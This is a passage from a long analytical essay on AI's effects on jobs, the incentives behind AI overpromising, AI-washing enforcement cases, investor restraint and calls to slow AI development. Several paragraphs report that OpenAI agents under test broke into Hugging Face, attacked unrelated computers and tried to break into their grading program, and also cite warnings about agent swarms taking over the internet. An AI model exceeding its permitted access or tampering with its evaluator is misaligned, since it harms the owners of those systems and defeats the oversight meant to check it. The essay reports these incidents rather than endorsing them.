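It is harder to establish whether AI caused the gap among young workers. American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms that pay more to borrow tend to hire less. But the occupations most sensitive to high rates, such as construction, mostly have low AI exposure. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers went from 17.9 points to 17.8. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. They concede that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may miss how higher rates affect office work.

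Earlier overhiring explains more of the decline. Technology firms hired huge numbers of people during the pandemic and then stopped. The relative position of young workers in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 took these workers below where they stood in 2018 and 2019, which a simple reversal of overhiring can't explain. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the result.

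Remote work may explain why junior hiring is weaker in jobs exposed to AI. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. The economists Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried the same measure on the ADP data, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. But Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher where more remote work was available. No one has explained why the data sets give different results.

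Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. It cuts the gap from 18 points to 9, because occupations exposed to AI employ more graduates. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8, which is no longer statistically significant. If education matters because the pandemic left students worse prepared, the lower figure is closer to AI's real effect. But if it matters because AI is best at the textbook knowledge that degrees teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

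A general hiring freeze would also hurt beginners most, because people without jobs depend on new hiring. American employers added only about 9,700 jobs a month in 2025, when uncertainty about tariffs discouraged them, and about 86,000 a month in 2026 up to October, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). If the freeze fully explained the gap, the gap should have started to close as hiring recovered, but it was still widening in June.

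AI probably explains some of the gap. The gap is concentrated in jobs where AI does the task rather than helps with it, which is hard to explain by interest rates or home working. Black Enterprise reports that even Daron Acemoglu, whose forecasts of AI's economic effects are among the lowest, told CNBC that evidence is mounting for an effect on entry-level jobs. But nobody can say with confidence whether AI accounts for a quarter of the gap or nearly all of it.

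### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. It counted 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts* (2026) gives 54,836 for all of 2025 and 12,742 for 2024.

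The monthly figures jump about wildly:

| 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| August | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The count fell 97% between May and October, then recovered in November. These swings follow the timing of big corporate announcements and the explanations in fashion, not changes in AI's ability to replace people.

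The *Challenger Report* also counts planned job cuts. In November, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, the industry's highest monthly total since at least 2012 (Blumenfeld, 2026). That month Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Some of the jobs covered by such an announcement will exist for years, and the company may decide not to cut others.

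Companies blamed more cuts on AI even as announced cuts of all kinds fell 41%, to 692,510. Much of that fall reflects unusually large government cuts in 2025, but even without government the total dropped by roughly a quarter. If AI were causing layoffs on top of the usual ones, one would expect the total to rise. It seems more likely that companies are giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway, although AI could have replaced some workers in a year when other causes of layoffs faded. By October "market and economic conditions" had overtaken AI as the most cited reason for the year, according to The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026).

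Companies have good reasons to attribute layoffs to AI. "We are becoming more efficient" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are down". Fabian Stephany, a researcher quoted in Outlook Business, suspects that firms use AI "to make good excuses". Doing so is a form of AI washing, which means overstating AI's part in a result or decision. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, says AI wasn't good enough before December 2025 to do any of the jobs firms were cutting. He invests in AI companies, so he benefits if the public doesn't blame them for layoffs, but the earlier scores on paid freelance work broadly support his claim.

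A company can truthfully attribute layoffs to AI even if no AI system does the work of the people it laid off. Some technology firms, for example, are cutting staff to pay for data centres. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, argues that the money for these jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI takes over the work, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026).

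The count can also understate AI's effect on jobs, since it leaves out hiring freezes and people who leave and aren't replaced. AI-attributed cuts average 13,000 a month, compared with well over a million layoffs and discharges in an ordinary month in the United States.

### Klarna's partial reversal

Both sides of the debate over AI and jobs cite Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the assistant's first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said that AI could already do all the jobs that people do, and the company largely stopped hiring.

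In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a human. Critics took this as proof that AI had not replaced anybody.

But Klarna kept the assistant. By late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the rehiring. Klarna's workforce had shrunk from about 5,500 in 2022 to around 3,000, mostly because it didn't replace people who left. Siemiatkowski's claim that AI could do every job was hype, and Klarna's rehiring refuted it. Still, if Klarna's figures are right, the displacement was largely real, and most of it would not have appeared in a count of layoffs.

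Business Today reports that Meta planned much smaller teams supported by AI, then scaled back parts of the plan after concerns about productivity, reliability and security, as well as resistance from employees. In February 2026, the payments company Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI lets smaller teams accomplish more. His claim will be easier to judge in a few years, once it is clear whether Block has kept its products running and growing without rehiring those people.

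### Are the large losses still to come?

People who expect large losses can argue that the data are too early to show them. Most of the employment studies stop in mid-2026, and agents that can finish a substantial share of paid freelance projects on their own arrived only that autumn. Andreessen's defence of the industry supports this argument, because if AI couldn't do the jobs until December 2025, three years of calm employment figures can't show what happens once it can.

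Firms also tend to stop hiring before they lay people off, so a larger change would first appear as a fall in hiring. They also tend to automate fastest in recessions, when they have to cut costs. The United States hasn't had a recession since language models became useful, which is why Goldman Sachs warned in October that a downturn could make job losses come sooner. The economist Peter Orszag, who runs the investment bank Lazard, expects AI's small effects on work so far to grow over the next five years, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026).

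Radiologists kept their jobs because AI did only part of the work and people still had to do the rest. As AI takes over more of the tasks in a job, a rise in demand adds less work for people. Past experience with tools that did part of a job is therefore a poor guide to the effects of AI that does the whole job.

Those who disagree point out that whole jobs have proved much harder to automate than individual tasks. Somebody has to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and many customers want to talk to a person. Firms also adopt new technology slowly, which gives workers time to find other work. Goldman's figure of 15 million displaced workers over ten years comes to about 125,000 a month, perhaps a tenth or less of the layoffs and discharges the American labour market already absorbs each month.

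AI also creates jobs. The Economist estimated that it had added roughly a million in America by September 2026, according to The Western Journal. Most of that figure comes from attributing all above-trend growth in technical occupations to AI, and The Economist cautioned that not all of that growth is due to AI. Goldman's estimate of 319,000 extra construction jobs connected with data centres is easier to believe, but these jobs last only until the buildings are finished. They also do little for people who live elsewhere and want a different kind of work, such as a graduate in Boston who wanted to be a market researcher.

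The two cases predict different things:

| What to watch | If large losses are coming | If they are not | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures from exposed jobs | Rise, including among experienced staff | Stay in line with other jobs | Falling up to June 2026 |
| Ages affected | The gap spreads upwards from 25 | It stays with beginners or closes | A possible small gap at 26 to 30 |
| Firms that use AI heavily | Output grows while staff numbers fall | Staff numbers hold or grow | Most executives report no effect |
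| Exposed jobs after a recession | They don't come back | They recover with the rest | No recession yet |

The second row may be the earliest warning. Among firms that ADP has followed since 2021, employment of people aged 26 to 30 grew about 7 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Among firms followed since 2018, the gap is 5 points and could be chance. In both sets, the gap is statistically insignificant after adjusting for education. If the gap persists and grows, it will be hard to argue that AI affects only beginners. For the first row, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors already cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

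For Amodei's forecast to come true, employment would have to fall much faster than it has anywhere in the data so far. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations, the closest available match to the entry-level white-collar jobs in his forecast, has fallen by about 3% a year since ChatGPT appeared. At that pace it would be about 22% below its 2022 level by May 2030. To halve between May 2025 and May 2030, it would have to fall about five times as fast from now on.

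The loss of beginners' jobs could do damage even if it never gets that far. Medical coders turn patients' records into billing codes, and the RAND dissertation describes hospitals where AI now handles the simple cases that new coders used to learn on. These hospitals need more expertise than before but have fewer ways to develop it. A firm that stops training beginners saves money immediately but may not notice the shortage of experienced staff for ten years.

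## Who gains from overpromising and what restrains it

Sebastian Siemiatkowski was wrong that AI could already do every job, and Elon Musk was wrong about self-driving cars for years in a row. Both still run their companies. A missed prediction about AI usually does little harm to the person who made it, who may have gained from it long before the predicted date.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

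Sociologists have studied this since the early 1990s, when the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente described it in his doctoral thesis, *Promising Technology* (1993). His account runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody promises that a technology will do something valuable.
2. The promise attracts money, staff and allies.
3. The allies plan around the promise, which turns it into a requirement that engineers have to meet and rivals have to match.
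4. The work produces results, often partial ones, which support the next promise.

Japan's Fifth Generation project of 1981 led American and British officials to pay for programmes of their own. Fear of being left behind if Japan built intelligent computers was enough to persuade them, whether or not they believed it would.

Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argue in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* that expectations about the future steer research, justify budgets and coordinate people who have never met. Moore's law is the usual example. Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling became a schedule for the whole industry, and chipmakers kept to it partly because each assumed the others would.

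A promise can survive a missed date because by then people have built laboratories, signed contracts and chosen careers, and most of them would rather accept a new date than give up. The promise may still come true. For years, Bill Gates predicted dates for speech recognition that proved too early, but the technology did eventually arrive.

Anthropic's 2026 stock-market filing shows commitments to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. About half falls due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion within twelve months. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, a rate of about $68 billion a year. Anthropic therefore owes slightly more for computing and infrastructure over the next year than its annual revenue at that rate, before it pays its staff.

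This isn't necessarily reckless. Revenue had grown 47% in one quarter, and the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). But Anthropic now needs its predictions to come roughly true, and so do its suppliers, two of which are also competitors. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google and up to $120.5 billion to the AI unit of Musk's company SpaceX.

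People who want to show that the promise is failing can also quote the filing, since Anthropic lost $104 billion in nine months. About $94 billion of that is an accounting charge, mostly on notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes gained value as the company's valuation rose, as Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) explains. Most of the loss therefore came from investors expecting more of Anthropic. The operating loss, which is closer to the result of running the business, was $567 million in the third quarter, including a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

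### Gartner's curve

The hype cycle, which Gartner introduced in 1995, is a much better-known account of technological promises. It plots expectations over time as a new technology climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises gently to a plateau where people use it productively.

Gartner's hype cycle curve is popular because it seems to fit some famous cases, such as the internet. But its vertical axis has no unit, so Gartner's analysts place each technology by judgement. Most technologies also don't seem to follow the whole curve. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany found that many technologies appeared on Gartner's charts for only one year, while only a handful followed the curve roughly as drawn. The Economist estimated in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) that perhaps a fifth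 of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Many spread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that did slump never recovered.

AI fits Gartner's hype cycle badly, since it has had at least two booms and two winters. Gartner moved generative AI into the cycle's trough in 2025, yet Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times its revenue in the same period a year earlier. Gartner could fairly reply that the cycle charts expectations, which can fall while sales rise, but then buyers can learn very little from a technology's place on it about whether a product is good.

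The hype cycle also predicts that recovery will follow disappointment, which suits anyone selling a disappointing product. Van Lente's account explains why people keep a promise alive but leaves open whether anyone will ever fulfil it.

### Who gains what

AI companies gain capital from overpromising. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion from its public share sale on 19 November 2026 and a private sale to investors including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). No ordinary software business could raise that much. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company had been boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, about what the American economy produces in a year. On the day of the sale, Dario Amodei wrote that sufficiently powerful AI "could" compress a century of scientific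 and medical progress into a decade. This was a conditional claim rather than a forecast, but share buyers were still most likely to remember that sentence.

Nvidia gains whichever AI company wins, because nearly all of them buy its chips. On an earnings call on 26 August 2026, Jensen Huang called AGI a senseless milestone, according to TechSpot. Eleven days later, on 6 September, he declared that AGI had arrived. He also mentioned that OpenAI had trained its new model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more about to come online.

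Executives at ordinary companies gain protection from blame, because a manager whose pilot fails can say she tried, while one who runs no pilot may have to explain why competitors are ahead. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, describes seeing too many AI budgets built around press releases and the fear of falling behind. He helps companies put AI to use for a living, so he could win clients by saying this, but he also sees more of these budgets than most people do. Consultants can profit from both the promise and the later disappointment, as the vendors who publish failure rates do.

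Researchers need grants, and an application that promises a transformation will usually beat one that promises a small improvement. The same pull affects academics who criticize technology. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, complains that these critics prefer to study the latest hyped technologies, which hardly anyone uses yet, over older ones that are hurting people now.

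Journalists gain readers from overpromising, but most of the exaggeration may not start with them. In the medical journal BMJ, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research from British universities with the news stories that followed. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. They also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. Nobody has shown that the same holds for AI, but if it does, a university press office could tone down its claims without losing coverage.

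### A bold date, with invented figures

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and its chief executive is thinking of announcing that it will build AGI within two years. All the numbers here are invented. The announcement raises the company's value by 30% now. There is an 80% chance that the company misses the date, and a miss costs it 10% of its original value later. With a boost *b*, a probability of missing *m* and a cost of missing *c*, the expected gain is

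*G* = *b* − *mc* = 30 − 0.8 × 10 = 22%

The announcement is very likely to turn out wrong and is still worth $22 billion on average. Changing one number at a time shows what could deter her:

| What changes | Sum | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 − 8 | +22% |
| The company is certain to miss | 30 − 10 | +20% |
| A miss costs 40% | 30 − 32 | −2% |
| Investors remember earlier misses, so the boost is only 5% | 5 − 8 | −3% |
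| There is also a 50% chance of a fraud case that costs another 50% | 22 − 25 | −3% |

As long as someone gains more from the boost a prediction brings than she loses when it fails, she benefits from predicting even a date she knows to be impossible. Making the prediction less likely to come true therefore hardly affects her incentive to make it. Discouraging such predictions requires a smaller boost or a larger penalty for missing the date.

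But comparing the bold date only with silence overstates its advantage, because she could also announce an honest date. Suppose an honest five-year date adds 20%, with a 20% chance of missing it and the same 10% cost. That is worth 18%, four points less than the bold date. If a miss cost 20%, the bold date would be worth 14% and the honest one 16%. The honest date pays better once a miss costs more than about 17%, well below the 37.5% at which the bold date starts to lose money.

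Executives also have less to lose from overpromising if they sell their shares before the predicted date, because they keep the gain from the higher price and leave any loss to the buyers. Anthropic's seven founders sold about $1.9 billion worth of shares in the offering but kept about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They would bear a good deal of the loss if their own predictions failed.

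### Critics who accept the sales pitch

Vinsel introduced the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that accepts a seller's claims as true and adds only that the results will be terrible. He later appeared on a Vice podcast to discuss claims that AI will kill everyone.

Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* recounts the writer Cory Doctorow's favourite example, which is Meta, the owner of Facebook. Critics accused the company of using data to control people's minds. But advertisers would like to buy a "mind-control ray", and Mark Zuckerberg has been selling something like it to investors. A more damaging criticism would have been that the advertising doesn't work nearly that well.

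Criti-hype also occurs in claims about job loss. Someone who denounces Anthropic for destroying half of all entry-level office jobs has accepted Amodei's forecast without checking it, and has helped to advertise a product that could do that work. To avoid criti-hype, a critic has to check the capability first. The warnings about AI agents in the summer of 2026 mostly avoided it, because they concerned something that had happened. During a test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store code and models. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

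In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that the people who warn that AGI is close and could be catastrophic wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. He says their announcements that language models would soon change the world gave AI companies free publicity, made them richer than they deserved and persuaded the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He grants that their intentions were mostly good.

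The best evidence for this comes from Sam Altman, who wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky has warned for more than twenty years that AI could kill everybody. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and with helping DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously.

Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) gives the fullest recent defence of the warnings, though he is arguing against the cruder theory that companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. He points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In the AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Answers in that survey shifted by decades depending on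 the wording, so the exact share means little. Several people also gave up money to warn of the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it.

This is a strong answer to the conspiracy theory, but it barely addresses Marcus's point about effects, because a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement. The better reply to Marcus is that he also says the warnings oversold the technology, and events have gone against him there. In the summer of 2025 he saw no evidence that language models could beat human scientists at anything beyond menial work such as autocomplete for coding. By September 2026 a language model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He could still be right that AGI won't arrive within the two to three years that some people were then predicting, since that period ends in 2028.

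People who believe AI poses a danger have only bad options. If they describe the danger, they may attract investors to the technology, and if they keep quiet, nobody prepares. Marcus would like them to describe it more calmly. That would have been good advice about the predicted dates, but even a calm account of a machine that might escape control makes the technology sound powerful enough to appeal to investors.

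### What the law allows

American law treats a vague boast, a prediction and a statement about a present product very differently.

Vague boasts, or puffery, are mostly legally safe, and predictions have more specific protection. In 1995 the US Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which shields listed companies from private lawsuits over failed forecasts. It applies mainly when the company labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or when the people suing can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

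The safe harbour has large gaps. It doesn't bind the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. It also doesn't cover private companies, which still include OpenAI, or statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic couldn't rely on it for its share sale in November. Even outside the safe harbour, courts give some protection to forecasts that come with specific warnings, which is one reason prospectuses list so many risks. Anthropic warned investors that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. Lawyers would have wanted such a warning included whether or not it also served as marketing.

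A claim about a present product is much riskier for the speaker than a forecast, because the facts already exist. Somebody who says "our cars will drive themselves next year" may believe it, but a speaker who says they already do can check whether that is true.

Tesla avoided liability in a shareholder lawsuit over its self-driving forecasts, despite ten years of wrong dates, but its product names nearly led California to suspend its licences. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the lawsuit, in which shareholders said Musk had misled them about self-driving, partly because the safe harbour protected statements about future plans. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers. The judge recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell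 cars in the state for 30 days. The department gave the company time to change its marketing, and dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to sell cars in California. Tesla then sued to overturn the finding.

### The AI-washing cases

The main American cases follow the same pattern, since nearly all of them concern what a product did when the company was selling it.

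In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers. Delphia had falsely told clients that it fed their data into AI that predicted which companies were about to do well. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser but couldn't support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, a total of $400,000, which is roughly the salary Karpf says Anthropic advertises for an entry-level job. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

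Nate is a far more serious case. The shopping app supposedly used AI to complete a purchase on any website with one tap, and its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. The company ran out of money in 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. If the accusations are accurate, he went beyond hype and lied about an automation rate he knew.

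The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, announced five cases in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. It agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past customers. Three other cases were against schemes that promised easy income from online shops run with AI, and the FTC said one of them had taken at least $25 million from its customers.

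The fifth was against Rytr, which sold a tool that could write fake customer reviews. The FTC finalised an order in December 2024 and cancelled it a year later, after a change of government, saying the order burdened innovation. How much the law restrains AI companies therefore depends a good deal on who enforces it.

A claim is easiest to challenge when it includes a precise number. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which said its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. In testing, the tool was 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance.

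None of these cases involved a leading AI developer, and none punished anyone for predicting AGI too soon. In the payoff example, they raise the penalty for false statements about the present but not the penalty for predicting a bold date, so a careful company learns to make its boldest claims about the future.

### Investors as a restraint

Investors can discourage overpromising by selling shares after a missed date or by ignoring the next promise. In November 2026 many of them seemed to be losing patience. Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers, who together managed $461 billion, between 6 and 12 November. The share who said companies were investing too much exceeded the share who said the opposite by a record 38 percentage points, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. Some 52% expected at least one of the giant data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months.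 Only 16% wanted companies to raise their capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

They had also started to sell. The net proportion of managers who were "overweight" in technology, meaning they held more than the sector's normal share, fell from 37% in October to 12%, the steepest monthly drop since 2006. That figure was still positive, so on balance these managers were betting that technology shares would do well even as they told companies to spend less.

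The survey measures managers' sentiment, which has been wrong before. Fortune (2025) reported that in the November 2025 survey, managers said for the first time in two decades that companies were overinvesting. Over the following year, customers bought far more AI than almost anyone had forecast. The managers may be right this time, but 169 opinions can't show that the spending won't pay off.

One week after the survey closed, investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at about $97. Some people find no contradiction in this. Brad Gerstner, an early investor in Anthropic, said his firm had cut its holdings in AI infrastructure and called the company one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. If others build too many data centres, computing gets cheaper and the companies that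 rent it benefit. That argument is weaker for Anthropic because it has committed in advance to $895 billion of computing.

Financial disclosure seems to have restrained investors more than general worry did. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After the company showed them its finances later that month, they lowered their estimates to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion. The valuations under discussion dropped to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion after the market fell on 5 November, but the eventual share price valued the company at around $1.4 or $1.5 trillion, close to buyers' estimates after the disclosure.

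### From motive to falsehood

Many people gain from bold claims, but that doesn't mean the claims are false, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI will pass some test next year. A disinterested expert then tells you it will, and this expert says yes 80% of the time when such a claim is true and 20% of the time when it's false. Your confidence should rise to 80%. If you hear it instead from a chip seller, who would say yes 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false, your confidence should rise only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. The seller's statement is very weak evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against it, so you have no reason to drop to 10%.

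When someone gains from a claim about AI, that is a reason to look for better evidence, but it's a poor way to decide who is right. Skeptics have interests too, and that doesn't make them wrong. Marcus has staked his reputation on the failure of language models, and short sellers profit when AI shares fall.

Company leaders have been among the most accurate forecasters of AI capabilities over the past two years. They see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so they know more than outsiders and can partly make their own forecasts come true. Some of their success may also be luck, because people who always say "soon" are right more often when progress is fast. Musk kept saying it about self-driving cars while progress was slow, and he was badly wrong. Company leaders' forecasts about jobs and growth have been much less accurate, and they have neither inside knowledge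 of those outcomes nor control over them.

### The call to slow down

A statement against the speaker's own interest deserves more weight, and in September 2026 the heads of the leading companies seemed to make one. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that AI companies have to improve their models more slowly (Murphy, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, 2026). Within hours, Altman wrote "I agree with Dario" and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (NDTV, *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

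Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of them could do. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to reach agreements with rivals such as China.

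One reading is that he means it. Alexander found that he was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race between developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. He held these views before he founded his company, so they did not begin as marketing for it. Others had reached the same view before his essay. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

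On a strategic reading, Amodei's plan would help Anthropic whether or not he means it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would shut out newcomers who can't afford to comply and keep the current leaders in place. The economist George Stigler argued more generally in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, goes further and calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. The plan's timing suits the strategic reading, since Anthropic sold its shares ten weeks later. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is real but notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay the sale.

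The plan's details are consistent with either a worried chief executive or a cynical one. Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting evaluators, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out, and every step that would slow it down depends on somebody else. That looks damning, but a sincere chief executive would also refuse to stop first, because each company might prefer that everybody slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

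Actions that go against a company's own interests would distinguish them better. OpenAI said it was putting off its share sale until after 2026 while it worked on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), though by October it was telling private investors how fast its revenue was growing. Anthropic promised to let its evaluators publish without its editorial control and not to black out findings just because they were unfavourable. Karpf doubts this can work without a law behind it, since bank supervisors have power only because governments require banks to admit them. If evaluators inside Anthropic published a harsh report and the company then delayed a model, that would be good evidence that he is wrong.

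The two readings are also compatible. Fortune (2026) made this point about an earlier essay by Amodei, in which the remedies he thought humanity needed matched the features that set Anthropic's products apart. People often come to believe what benefits them, and a founder who built a company around safety would naturally use it as a selling point.

Neither reading settles whether Amodei is right about the danger. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This claim about capability has a deadline between March and September 2027, but he gave no probability, and because he wrote only that it "could" happen, the claim would not be disproved if nothing happened. The Hugging Face break-in supports the direction of the claim, but the predicted jump from one website to all of them within a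 year rests mostly on his judgement of how fast the models are improving. The people best placed to check that judgement work at Anthropic or need the company to give them access.
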